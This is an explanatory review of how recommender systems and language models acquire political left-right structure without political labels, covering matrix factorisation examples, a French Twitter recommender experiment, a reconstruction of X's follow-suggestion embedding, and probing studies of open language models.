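# Latent political orientation in language and recommender models trained without political labels

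## What political orientation in a model means and how it is measured

Latent political orientation is political structure that a machine-learning model's internal numbers acquire during training, without political labels or a design goal of capturing politics. Researchers have found it in recommender systems, which choose what each user of a platform sees, and in large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. After training, researchers can often order a platform's users, or the politicians a language model writes about, from left to right using only these numbers.

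In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a small recommender on a table of how often nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to different websites. The table didn't include the users' parties, votes or survey answers. They then compared the recommender with separate estimates of the users' politics and found that some of its internal dimensions correlated with left-right position.

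### Positions and directions

A recommender of this kind represents each user and each item by a list of numbers called an embedding. If the list has two numbers, the embedding is a point on a plane, and users who have shared similar things end up near each other. Faverjon and colleagues used twelve numbers, but the geometry works the same way. To score an item for a user, the recommender multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives the inner product. For a user at (2, 1), an item at (3, 0) scores 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 and an item at (0, 3) scores 2×0 + 1×3 = 3, so the first item ranks higher.

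In a language model, the comparable numbers are activations, which the network computes at each layer as it processes an input. They change with the input, so a prompt about Elizabeth Warren produces a different set than a prompt about Rand Paul. Each set is again a point in a space with many more than two dimensions.

Each user is a dot on the sheet, and a straight line can cross the sheet at any angle. Each dot has a closest point on that line. If those points run in order from the most left-wing user at one end to the most right-wing at the other, the line is a political direction. The line may slant across the sheet, because the political order can depend on both numbers together and not show in either alone. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such lines in three open language models, using linear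 probes (simple models that predict a known score from activations).

"Trained without political labels" means that the training goal does not involve ideology. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and a recommender learns to predict what a user will click, share or follow. The training data still contain a lot of politics. A language model's training text often explicitly calls a senator conservative or a newspaper left-wing, while a table of shared links contains no such descriptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the ideology scores they used as a benchmark are probably somewhere in the models' training text.

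Researchers use political labels after training, to interpret what the model has learned. *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades* (2021), for instance, placed Reddit communities in a space according to how they passed on political news, and used the communities' known leanings only to check the result. In tests on artificial data, its method worked better the more polarised the population was, which makes sense because a division that hardly affects what people share leaves little for any method to detect.

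### Encode, use and lean

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse. A model *encodes* political information if someone can read that information from its internal numbers. It *uses* the information if the information affects its output. It *leans* if its output favours one side.

A model can encode political orientation without using it. Suppose the first number in every user's embedding is exactly that user's left-right position, and the first number in every item's embedding is zero. The users' politics can be read directly from their embeddings, but the inner product multiplies that number by zero, so it never affects a recommendation. There is weaker evidence of this in a language model. In Vicuna-7b, one of the three models Kim and colleagues studied, the component whose activations best predicted politicians' ideology was in the 24th of 32 layers, but when they altered activations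 in the middle-to-last layers, the text barely changed. This is less conclusive than the recommender example because the rest of the network may have compensated for the change.

A feed can use political information without leaning left or right, for example by showing left-wing posts to left-wing users and right-wing posts to right-wing users in equal measure. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found a similar pattern among the users that X, formerly Twitter, recommended most during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Left- and right-leaning accounts mostly received recommendations from their own side, and balanced accounts received a roughly even mix. X may still lean in other parts of the feed. Because this kind of audit examines only output, it cannot show which internal numbers were responsible.

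A system can lean politically without representing anyone's politics. For example, if a site shows every visitor the same ten most-shared articles and its most active sharers are conservative, the list will lean right.

Encoding and use are not fully separable, because a system's output cannot depend on information the system does not contain. Use therefore always implies encoding, though perhaps not in a linear form. In practice the claims are often true together, and researchers may then measure one and report another. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered essays of all three models were rated on the liberal side of a seven-point scale, but the probe readings for one of them, Mistral-7b, suggested a conservative skew. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, a probe reading cannot replace a rating of what the model writes.

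### Positions from votes

To call a direction political, researchers need political positions from outside the model. For American politicians, they usually use DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on their yea and nay votes on bills.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, explain the idea with a road atlas. Given a table of driving distances between cities, a person can draw a map of the cities with a ruler and compass. For legislators, disagreement takes the place of distance. Two senators who both vote on 500 bills and vote differently on 200 of them have a disagreement score of 0.40. In the Senate of 1967–68, the score was 0.10 for the two Alabama Democrats, Sparkman and Hill, and 0.63 for President Johnson (whose announced positions count as votes) and the Arizona Republican Paul Fannin. The map therefore places Sparkman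 and Hill close together and Johnson and Fannin far apart.

The full method works from the votes themselves and places bills on the map as well as legislators. It draws a cutting line for each roll call, with predicted yeas on one side and predicted nays on the other. A legislator far from the line is very likely to vote as predicted, while one on the line is equally likely to vote yea or nay. For example, the Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 to 20, and the cutting line misclassified only three senators. To make scores comparable across Congresses, the method lets a legislator's position move over a career only along a straight line.

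The table does not include the subject of any bill, and rotating the map does not change the distances between points. Political scientists choose the names "liberal" and "conservative" by looking at where particular legislators appear on the map.

### Positions from follows

Most people never vote in a legislature, but millions follow politicians online. Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015), treated each decision to follow a politician as something like a roll-call vote, on the assumption that people prefer to follow politicians who stand near them. In the notation of Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, who applied the model to France:

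P(user *i* follows politician *j*) = logit⁻¹(αᵢ + βⱼ − γ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖²)

Here φᵢ and φⱼ are the positions of the user and the politician, α adjusts for users who follow many accounts, β adjusts for politicians with many followers, and γ sets how strongly the distance between the two positions affects the probability of a follow. The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability. The positions are unknown, so the computer searches for those that make the observed follows most likely. This is slow with nearly a million users, so Vendeville and colleagues used correspondence analysis, a faster approximation that compresses a large table into a few dimensions.

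Barberá checked the American positions against DW-NOMINATE by correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exact opposites) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The correlation was 0.941 for the House and 0.954 for the Senate, but much lower within the parties, at 0.546 for Republicans and 0.610 for Democrats. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from telling the two parties apart, which is easy in a Congress this divided. The same caution applies to any correlation with DW-NOMINATE across a whole Congress.

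The positions that scaling produces have no units and no guaranteed meaning. *Inferring Attitudinal Spaces in Social Networks* (2022) provided the method that the French studies use to interpret them. It relies on expert surveys such as the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists (421 in the 2019 round) place European parties on scales such as left to right, European integration and immigration. The series now runs from 1999 to 2024 (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on Political Party Positioning in Europe*). Researchers average the positions of each party's members of parliament to get a party position on the unlabelled map, then find the stretch, rotation and shift that best match the party positions to the experts' scales. They apply the same transformation to every user. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) did this for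 Germany with the followers of 433 members of parliament.

For France, Vendeville and colleagues collected the followers of 883 parliamentarians in February 2023 and kept the 978,206 who followed at least three. After calibration, party positions correlated with those assigned by experts at 0.94 on average. A high correlation was almost certain, because a fit with ten dimensions and only eleven parties is very flexible.

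Their better test used profile descriptions, in which some users call themselves left-wing or right-wing. These descriptions had played no part in the scaling. The test measured AUC, the chance that the scale places a randomly chosen right-wing user further right than a randomly chosen left-wing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With human annotators reading the profiles, AUC reached 0.992 on the left-right scale. It was about 0.90 for populists against members of elites on the 2023 anti-elite scale. On the environment scale, where a language model sorted the profiles instead of people, it was only about 0.65. People who state their politics in a profile are presumably the easiest to place, so 0.992 is best taken as an upper limit.

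Scaling makes it less puzzling that a model trained without political labels could learn a political orientation. It takes a table of choices with no political labels and looks for hidden positions that would account for the choices. Recommenders built on matrix factorisation (approximating a table of users by items with short lists of numbers) do much the same, so if scaling finds left and right, they may well find them too. However, Barberá chose politicians, think tanks and news outlets as the Twitter accounts to analyse because the main division across all of Twitter might have been some other personal trait. A recommender's table isn't narrowed in this way. It mixes politics with everything else people link to, so the recommender will learn a political dimension only if doing so improves its predictions.

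### Ratings of news outlets

Newspapers have no voting records, so their political positions have to be measured another way. Ad Fontes Media, an American rating company, has groups of at least three analysts read individual articles, including one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. It combines the article ratings into a score for the outlet. Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores of the 400 most popular outlets to run from −1 to 1, like DW-NOMINATE scores.

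Vendeville and colleagues placed 400 French media sites by their audience instead of using a panel to read the articles. A site's position is the average position of the users who linked to it, with each user counted once regardless of how often they posted. If many right-wing users link to a centrist paper, whether in approval or anger, the audience measure would place it further right than the panel would.

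### One axis or several

A single score describes political orientation well in the United States because most political disagreements there now divide people along the same line. McCarty and colleagues estimate that one dimension accounted for about 93 percent of votes in the 2007–08 Congress. Between roughly 1937 and 1970, a second dimension was needed because a Southern Democrat could support his party on economic policy and oppose voting rights for Black Americans. That dimension faded as the regional split within the Democratic Party disappeared.

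France has many parties and more than one political division. Faverjon and colleagues note that hostility to elites is strong on both the far left and the far right, so a left-right axis cannot rank people by it, and measuring it requires a second axis. An earlier French study, *Your most telling friends* (2021), interpreted the second axis as attitudes to European integration. *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure across social media* (Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between anti-elite and anti-EU positions among French X users, so the two interpretations are similar.

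That study compared the X users with 1,417 respondents to a national survey on eight political attitudes. Two axes accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation among the X users. Among the survey respondents, two axes accounted for only about 50 percent, and it took seven to reach 90. Part of the gap may be real, since people who follow several politicians probably hold more consistent opinions than the general public. But the X users' positions were all estimated from the same follows and fitted to a handful of parties, which makes the attitudes more correlated with one another. The survey measured each attitude with a single question, which makes its data noisier.

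The measure a researcher chooses limits what they can find inside a model. A direction fitted to DW-NOMINATE reflects American politics, and Kim and colleagues warn that a single axis may work less well for countries with less polarised politics.

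## How a recommender learns left and right from what people share

Matrix factorisation predicts the missing entries of a large table. A platform's table, R, has a row for each user and a column for each item, and it is mostly empty because each user sees only a small fraction of the items. The method approximates R as the product of two much smaller tables, R ≈ PQᵀ. P holds a short list of numbers for each user, and Q holds a list of the same length for each item. The predicted entry for a user and an item is the inner product of their two lists, p·q. The computer adjusts the numbers in P and Q until the predictions are as close as possible to the known entries, and the platform then recommends the items with the highest predicted scores.

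Each position in the lists is a factor, or dimension, and no engineer decides what it stands for. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) wrote in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that some factors learned from film ratings might capture recognisable qualities, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, and others might be "completely uninterpretable".

### Four users and five outlets

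Suppose four people share links to five news outlets. A and B link to L1, L2 and M, while C and D link to M, R1 and R2.

| User | L1 | L2 | M | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The names of the outlets hint at their politics, but the computer receives only the ones and zeros.

With one number per user and per outlet, the model can do no better than learn popularity. Every user gets 1, M gets 1, and the other four outlets get 0.5. The predictions for M are right for every user. The other sixteen predictions are all 0.5, halfway between 1 for users who share the outlet and 0 for users who don't, so the total squared error is 16 × 0.25 = 4.

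A second number for each user and outlet can remove this error. The predictions for L1 and L2 have to go up for A and B and down for C and D, and the predictions for R1 and R2 have to move the opposite way. The second number is therefore +1 for A and B, −1 for C and D, +0.5 for L1 and L2, 0 for M, and −0.5 for R1 and R2. User A is now at (1, 1) and outlet R1 at (0.5, −0.5), so A's score for R1 is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0, as in the table. All twenty predictions now match the table exactly. The second factor is a left-right axis with the centrist outlet in the middle, and it appeared because it was the most efficient way to reduce the error.

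Singular value decomposition, the standard way to find the best factors for a complete table, orders the factors by their singular values, which measure their size. Here the singular values are √8 (about 2.83) for popularity and 2 for left-right. Their squares, 8 and 4, add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, so the left-right factor accounts for a third of the total.

The axis affects what a new user sees. If a fifth user has shared only L1, the closest fit puts that user at (0.25, 0.5). The scores are then 0.375 for L2, 0.25 for M and −0.125 for R1 and R2. The recommender ranks L2 first, although twice as many people have shared M as L2.

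The sign and zero point of the axis are arbitrary. Swapping plus and minus on the axis for both users and outlets changes no prediction, so "left" could just as well be negative. The zero point can also move, so a user at zero is not necessarily a moderate. For example, if A and B shift to 0 and C and D to −2, every score stays the same as long as the outlets' first numbers change to 1 for L1 and L2 and 0 for R1 and R2. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the zero point, scale and sign are all arbitrary in a closely related model, which X uses to score fact-checking notes. Training settings determine which of the equivalent solutions the model learns.

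### The same table without negative numbers

Many recommenders, including the French one below, allow only zero and positive numbers, which changes how they represent political information. A's score for R1 has to be 0, and a sum of products of non-negative numbers is 0 only if every product is 0. So A and R1 can't both have a positive number on the same factor.

For the toy table, the solution has one factor for each side. A and B are at (1, 0), and C and D at (0, 1). L1 and L2 are at (1, 0), R1 and R2 at (0, 1), and M, which both sides share, at (1, 1). The predictions are again perfect. The first factor measures only how far someone belongs to the left-wing audience, and the second does the same for the right, so neither runs from left to right. Subtracting the second number from the first still recovers the left-right axis, with A and B at +1 and C and D at −1.

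One-sided factors are easier to interpret. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) describes them as "additive parts-based", because each entry is a sum of contributions with nothing subtracted. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu and Huang (2018) explain that nonnegative matrix factorization can recover the factors that generated a table, apart from trivial differences such as their order and scale. The toy table is such a case, since mixing its two factors would require a negative number somewhere. Real tables are messier, and the 2014 paper warns that slightly different settings can produce different factors.

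### Earlier maps of users, communities and channels

Researchers extracted political leanings from tables of behaviour before the French experiment, and the early work did so deliberately. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) described a recommender designed to covertly infer a private attribute, such as political affiliation. It needs labels from users who have disclosed the attribute, which it uses to choose items, such as films, that a new user's ratings will reveal it through. Lahoti, Garimella and Gionis (2017), in *Joint Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Learning Ideological Leaning on Twitter*, did not need labels. They factorised two tables together, one of users' ties to each other and one of the sources they shared, and required each user to have the same numbers in both. The resulting scores for media sources correlated at 0.9 with existing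 ideology scores. However, the researchers built the model to find ideology and ran it on controversial topics, so their result is little evidence of what a recommender learns without that aim.

In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) placed 10,006 Reddit communities in a 150-dimensional space based on who commented where in 5.1 billion comments, without using the text. They then built a partisan axis by taking the difference between the positions of r/democrats and r/Conservative and averaging it with the nine most similar differences between other pairs of similar communities. Among communities that state a political affiliation, the correlation between that affiliation and the community's score on the axis was 0.92. Among communities about particular cities, the correlation between the score and the Republican margin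 in the 2016 election was only 0.39, but a city's Reddit users are not a representative sample of its voters.

A community can be far to the left or right on this axis without discussing politics. The gaming community r/LesbianGamers scored 2.2 standard deviations to the left of the average because its members resemble those of left-wing communities, but it scored below average on a separate measure of how political a community is.

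*Tube2Vec* (Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extended the Reddit map to 44,000 YouTube channels. The researchers placed each channel at the average position of the communities that linked to it, and built two other maps for comparison, one from video titles and descriptions and one from YouTube's own recommendations. On 113 channels with existing political labels, the sharing map agreed best with the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.67, against 0.49 for recommendations and 0.37 for text. This comparison is biased towards the sharing map, because the researchers located the partisan dimension in the other two maps by training a model to reproduce the sharing map's scores. When paid workers ranked 100 news and politics channels instead, the sharing and recommendation maps had similar correlations, at 0.38 and 0.39.

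Unlike these projects, Faverjon and Ramaciotti's 2023 pilot, *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*, examined a recommender trained only to recommend. It led to the larger 2026 study.

### Training a recommender on French Twitter

Faverjon and colleagues call their experiment semi-synthetic because the people and their links are real, but the researchers trained the recommender themselves. Twitter's data access let them see what users had posted, but not what the platform had recommended to those users or how its model worked. With their own model, they could inspect every number.

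The researchers started with 361,831 French Twitter users whose political positions an earlier project had estimated from the politicians they followed in 2019. Each user had one score from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) and another from 0 to 10 for hostility to elites and institutions. The researchers drew about 40,000 of these users at random and collected up to 3,200 of each one's latest tweets. Of these tweets, 23,534,803 linked to a site outside Twitter. The links led to 426,014 web domains, which became the items in the training table.

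The model used non-negative matrix factorisation. The researchers tried different numbers of dimensions, and twelve gave the best predictions on links they had held back from training. The model missed patterns with fewer dimensions and fitted noise in the training data with more. They measured accuracy with Hits@10, the share of a user's top ten recommendations found among the held-back links. The model reached 0.35, or three to four correct domains out of ten, where random guessing would score about 0.0001. It therefore worked well as a recommender, which matters because a political pattern in a model that could not recommend would be weak evidence about real recommenders.

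### The attribution factor

To find out which of the twelve dimensions had anything to do with politics, Faverjon and colleagues defined a local attribution factor:

Sⱼ(φ) = (E[Lⱼ | Φ = φ] − E[Lⱼ]) / σⱼ

Here Lⱼ is a user's position on dimension j, Φ is an attribute such as left-right position, and φ is one value of it. The formula takes the average position on dimension j of users with that value, subtracts the average of all users, and divides by the standard deviation σⱼ, the typical spread of users on that dimension. Suppose all users average 0.02 on a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.04, and those at position 1 on the left-right scale average 0.08. Their local factor is (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.04 = 1.5. If politics made no difference to the dimension, the factor would be 0 at every left-right position.

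The global attribution factor is the average absolute value of the local factor over the whole scale. It is a distance in standard deviations, so unlike a correlation, it can exceed 1. It gives each stretch of the scale the same weight, however many users are there. A dimension that picks out a small far-left group can therefore have a high global factor even if it hardly distinguishes the many users nearer the centre.

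The paper numbers its dimensions L0 to L11 (unrelated to the outlets in the toy example). Two stood out on the left-right scale: L3, with a global factor of 0.59, and L4, with 0.94. Hostility to elites had its highest values on L6 (0.44) and L4 (0.29). No dimension exceeded 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender.

To see which side each dimension represented, the researchers plotted the political scores of the users with the highest values on it, from the top 0.5 percent to the top 25 percent. Users high on L3 were on the right, and users high on L4 were on the left. One passage of the paper reverses the two, but the plot's caption and the results for media outlets both support this reading. Both groups were also more hostile to elites than average, in line with the usual French pattern.

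The toy table suggests that the split may come from the ban on negative numbers. That ban is enough to turn one axis into two one-sided factors, and a recommender without it could learn a single axis from the same links. Faverjon and colleagues instead take the split as a clue that recommenders model left and right as separate groups rather than ends of a scale.

One-sided factors also help explain the results of an undated poster on an early version of the experiment, Faverjon's *Can recommendation algorithms learn users political attitudes?* The best correlation between left-right position and any single dimension was only 0.27. Someone with a zero on the left-wing dimension may be a centrist, a conservative or a person who shares nothing political, so one such dimension cannot rank everyone from left to right. A linear model that combined all the dimensions reached a correlation of 0.62,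 which is moderately good but leaves more than half of the variation in people's positions unexplained.

### A check against the outlets

The users' political scores are estimates, so a second source of evidence is useful. The recommender places web domains in the same space as users, and an earlier study had sorted 440 French media outlets into categories by which outlets linked to each other. That sorting did not depend on whom Twitter users followed.

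The categories fitted the dimensions well. On L3, outlets the earlier study had called "Identitarian" stood out most, with an attribution factor of 1.18, followed by "Right Wing" outlets at 0.81. On L4, "Left Wing" outlets had a factor of 1.77, far ahead of local news at 0.48.

*How do recommendation algorithms learn and leverage political preferences of users?* (Faverjon, 2023) lists the ten domains with the highest values on each dimension in an earlier run. The left-wing list includes the newspaper L'Humanité, the investigative site Mediapart and the petition platform change.org. The right-wing list includes the conservative daily Le Figaro, the far-right site Fdesouche and the French services of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The recommender could learn only from who shares each domain, which is why the lists include a petition platform with no editorial line and Russian state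 media that do not belong to the French right.

These dimensions also affected what the model recommended, since shrinking them moved every group's recommendations towards centrist outlets.

### Politics or something that goes with it

Younger users in the sample were further left than older ones, and women were further left than men. The low factors for age and gender are evidence that the seemingly political dimension was not really separating the young from the old. But these factors may be low partly because the researchers used software to guess age and gender from profile texts and photos, and wrong guesses weaken any association.

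The researchers also checked L3 and L4 against the language of users' profiles, their occupations and their declared interests. The strongest links were with language (0.45), an interest in ecology (0.4) and age (up to 0.3). These are all weaker than the links with left-right position (0.59 and 0.94), but the figure for ecology is not far below 0.59. An interest in ecology is also hard to separate from politics in a country with a green party on the left. Occupation is the weakest control, because the researchers could match only 20.5 percent of users to one of their five main occupational classes.

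Unmeasured attributes, such as religion or region, could still explain part of the pattern. Faverjon and colleagues accept that they cannot show that left-right position causes a user's place in the recommender's space. On Twitter, people who follow left-wing politicians see the links those politicians post and may share them for that reason, so follows and shares would agree partly because following influences sharing. The platform's own recommender also influenced what people saw before they shared it. Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly to avoid this problem, since it had used little personalised recommendation.

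The doubts do not undermine the claim that the model encodes political position, because anyone with its numbers can estimate a user's politics, whatever the reason for the connection. The doubts matter more for explaining why the connection exists. The experiment shows that a table of shared links is enough to produce political dimensions, but not how much of the pattern in the table comes from conviction, social background or exposure.

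### From politically engaged users to a whole platform

Everyone in the sample followed at least three French members of parliament, according to Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales in *How algorithms recommend political content on social networks*. The 2026 paper presents this as an advantage, because earlier research has found that ideological positions describe the behaviour of such people well. The sample is therefore useful for studying how the structure forms, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the structure would form among users in general.

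If we add four people to the toy table who all share the same three recipe sites and no news, they form a separate block with a singular value of √12, about 3.46, which is larger than that of either news factor. A recommender with only two factors would use one for recipes and one for the popularity of news outlets, and it would lose the distinction between left and right. A's scores for L1 and R1 would both be 0.5. A third factor would restore the political axis. Whether a recommender learns left and right therefore depends on both the number of dimensions and how much of the users' behaviour politics explains. Even in the French sample, some dimensions captured other things. Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales label one of them, also called L1, a tendency towards business and IT. Their slides list the users' interest in politics and the number of dimensions among the reasons why the results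 might not generalise.

A commercial recommender has far more data and dimensions than the French model. X has described a system that learns positions for users and posts from follows, shares and other engagement, then ranks posts by inner product, as the French model does. Faverjon and colleagues argue that the extra signals would probably preserve the political structure, because people's politics also affect whom they follow and what they like. This is plausible, but X trains its system for a different goal and on a much less political population, so the argument needs to be tested on X's own recommendations.

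## The political direction found in X's recommender

X does not publish the positions that its recommender assigns to users. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) estimated these positions by collecting recommendations that X had made and working out which positions would produce them. They found a direction in the estimated positions that correlated with users' left-right position at 0.887. This correlation is very high, but part of it may come from the data they used to build the estimate.

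### The donated recommendations

The study used "Who to follow", the panel in which X suggests accounts, usually three at a time. In autumn 2022 the researchers advertised a browser plug-in on the platform, in French newspapers and on French radio. Anyone who installed it received an analysis of the political diversity of their feed, and the plug-in sent the researchers every suggestion X displayed. Between January 2023 and May 2024 it recorded 2,549,008 suggestions to 682 volunteers.

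The suggestions covered more than 105,000 accounts. The researchers kept the 26,338 that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, and adding the volunteers brought the population to 26,509. These accounts were not typical of X's users, since the median account had 7,987 followers and up to 30 percent had the blue check mark that the platform then gave to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The volunteers who answered a short survey were mostly left-leaning men over 35.

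The researchers also collected the 4,441,670 follows among these accounts, compared with only 110,164 pairs of a volunteer and a suggested account. For 8,249 of the accounts, an earlier project had estimated a left-right position and a degree of hostility to elites, based on which members of parliament they followed.

### Working back from recommendations to positions

The platform's engineers had described their embedding in scientific papers under the name TwHIN, short for "Twitter heterogeneous information network". It gives every account a list of 256 numbers. It also gives a list of 256 numbers to each type of relationship, such as "follows" or "likes". The score for a possible link is

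f = (φₛ + φᵣ)ᵀφₜ

Here φₛ is the position of the source (the user who receives the suggestion), φₜ is the position of the target (the account X might suggest), and φᵣ corresponds to the type of relationship. The raised T means the formula takes the inner product of the two lists.

Suppose each position had two numbers instead of 256, with a user at (2, 1) and two accounts at (3, 0) and (1, 3). The accounts' plain inner products with the user are 6 and 5. If the "Who to follow" relationship is (0, 1), the user's side of the formula becomes (2, 2) and the scores become 6 and 8, so the second account now ranks first. Multiplying out the formula gives φₛᵀφₜ + φᵣᵀφₜ. Only the first term depends on the user. The second adds the same amount to an account's score for every user, which favors the kind of account that X tends to suggest.

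Bouchaud and Ramaciotti knew this formula but none of the positions, so they had a computer search for positions that gave high scores to links in their data and low scores to links that were absent from it. For each type of relationship *r*, the search used the quantity

Lᵣ = Σ log σ(f(e)) + Σ log σ(−f(e′))

The first sum runs over real links *e* and the second over false links *e′*. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A real link with a score of 2 adds log 0.88, or −0.13, to the total. A false link with the same score adds log 0.12, or −2.13, which is a much heavier penalty. (The researchers call Lᵣ a loss, which a computer would normally make as small as possible, but in the form they print, larger values are better.) They combined the two types of relationship in a weighted sum:

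L = αL_WTF + (1 − α)L_Follow

L_WTF covers the "Who to follow" suggestions, and α sets how much each suggestion counts relative to each follow.

The researchers couldn't see which accounts X had considered and rejected, so they made three false links for each real one by replacing the real link's target with another account. Some replacements were random, some favoured accounts that appear often in the data, and some were friends of friends whom X had not suggested. Friends of friends are the hardest to tell from real suggestions, because 62.4 percent of the real suggestions were also friends of friends.

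The best value of α was 0.626. On the data used for tuning, this mixture reached an AUC of 0.756, while suggestions alone and follows alone each stayed below 0.65.

In the final test, the researchers used suggestions they had held back. The reconstruction scored a real suggestion above a friend of a friend that X had not suggested 70 percent of the time, an AUC of 0.700. Three simple rules, which picked friends of friends at random, by their number of followers, or by how many of the user's own contacts followed them, scored 0.42 to 0.47, worse than chance. These rules are weak baselines, probably because they can only pick friends of friends and so miss more than a third of what X suggests. In a test that looks harder, the researchers mixed real suggestions with 100 friends of friends that X had not suggested, and the reconstruction ranked a real suggestion first 72.5 percent of the time.

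The reconstruction therefore reproduces much of X's behaviour but also misses a good deal of it. Some misses are unavoidable because X adjusts its list of recommendations after the embedding step, for instance to add variety or apply moderation rules.

### How stable the reconstruction is

The researchers tested how much the positions depended on details of the data by rebuilding the embedding under altered conditions. They stretched, rotated and shifted the new positions to best fit the original ones, then measured the match using R², where 1 is a perfect match. Repeated runs on the same data gave about 0.85. The plug-in did not work on phones, so they added artificial suggestions to imitate those it had missed, and even the most pessimistic version gave 0.82. Using only suggestions from before May 2023, when the platform was changing its policies, gave 0.78, and using only those from after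 gave 0.77.

The choice of volunteers mattered more. R² fell to 0.65 when the reconstruction used only suggestions made to men, 0.61 when it used only those made to left-leaning volunteers, and 0.55 when it used only those made to volunteers over 35. Smaller groups also supply less data, so not all of the fall comes from their age, sex or politics. All these tests compare one reconstruction with another, and only X could compare a reconstruction with the real embedding.

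### Canonical correlation analysis

The next step was to look for politics in the 256 numbers. Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of measurements of the same people and finds the combination of each set that correlates best with the other. Here one set was a user's 256 numbers and the other was a single attribute, such as left-right position. The method then amounts to finding one direction *w* in the embedding space:

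w = the direction for which corr(Φw, a) is highest

Φ is the table of all users' positions, Φw lists how far along the direction each user lies, and *a* lists the users' values on the attribute. With one attribute, the search gives the same direction as an ordinary linear regression that predicts the attribute from the 256 numbers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the search separately for each attribute.

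| Attribute | Source of the attribute | Correlation along the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | Members of parliament the user follows | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | Members of parliament the user follows | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | Topics of the user's last 200 posts | 0.848 |
| Popularity | Number of followers | 0.730 |
| Age | Profile text and photo | 0.562 |
| Gender | Profile text and photo | 0.384 |

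The figures for age and gender may again be too low because of wrong guesses by software.

A search through 256 dimensions will find some correlation even in noise. To measure how much, the researchers shuffled the left-right scores among the users and repeated the search 10,000 times. Only 1 percent of the shuffled searches reached a correlation of about 0.194, so chance explains very little of the observed 0.887. A more direct check would be to find the direction using some users and measure the correlation on others. The main article doesn't report that correlation, but it would probably be close to 0.887, since a standard correction for the number of dimensions lowers the figure only to about 0.88.

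To check whether the direction also worked for the more than 18,000 accounts with no political score, the researchers identified the words, hashtags and followed accounts that were unusually common among accounts at each end of the line. These matched the expected politics. Followers of three parties also fell in order from left to right: the left-wing La France Insoumise, President Macron's Renaissance, and the far-right Rassemblement National.

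If X's embedding has a political direction, that direction is likely to affect recommendations because of how the score is calculated. The personal part of the score multiplies the two accounts' positions along the political direction, then adds the contribution of every other direction. For a user at +2 on the political direction, an account at +2 gains 4 points and an account at −2 loses 4. In the reconstruction, at least, the direction did affect the suggestions, which became more politically diverse when the researchers removed it.

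### Politics or age under another name

Left-right position in this population was only weakly correlated with age (0.128) and gender (−0.079), so the political direction is unlikely to be a stand-in for either. Age accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in political position, so age as measured here cannot have produced a match of 0.887.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 0 for perpendicular lines and 1 or −1 for parallel ones. The largest value, between age and interest in news, was 0.304, the only one distinguishable from chance. They conclude that the recommender stores left-right position almost separately from the other attributes.

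Perpendicular directions are limited evidence that the directions carry unrelated information. In a space of 256 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in absolute value, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. The axes of a chart of height against weight are perpendicular, for example, but taller people are heavier on average. Similarly, in the reconstruction, users' positions on the age direction correlated with their positions on the news direction (0.620) and the anti-elite direction (−0.524).

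The correlations between positions are therefore more useful for judging whether the political direction reflects some other attribute. Accounts' positions on it correlated at 0.172 with their positions on the age direction, −0.275 with gender and 0.404 with popularity. Accounts further to the right tended to be more popular, but none of these correlations is high enough to reproduce the political ordering of accounts. As in the experiment on shared links, unmeasured attributes could account for some of the ordering.

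### Follows on both sides of the comparison

The more serious doubt is that the comparison uses the follower network twice. The political scores are based on which members of parliament people follow, and the reconstructed embedding also comes largely from follows. Each suggestion counts 1.67 times as much as each follow in the weighted sum, but there are 40 times as many follows, so follows make up about 96 percent of the total weight.

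A high correlation alone doesn't show whether the politics is in X's recommender or in the follower network. If X suggested accounts at random, the suggestions would contain no political information, but the follows would still put the reconstructed positions in a left-right order, because people on the left and right follow different accounts. Canonical correlation analysis would find that order, which would match scores that also came from follows.

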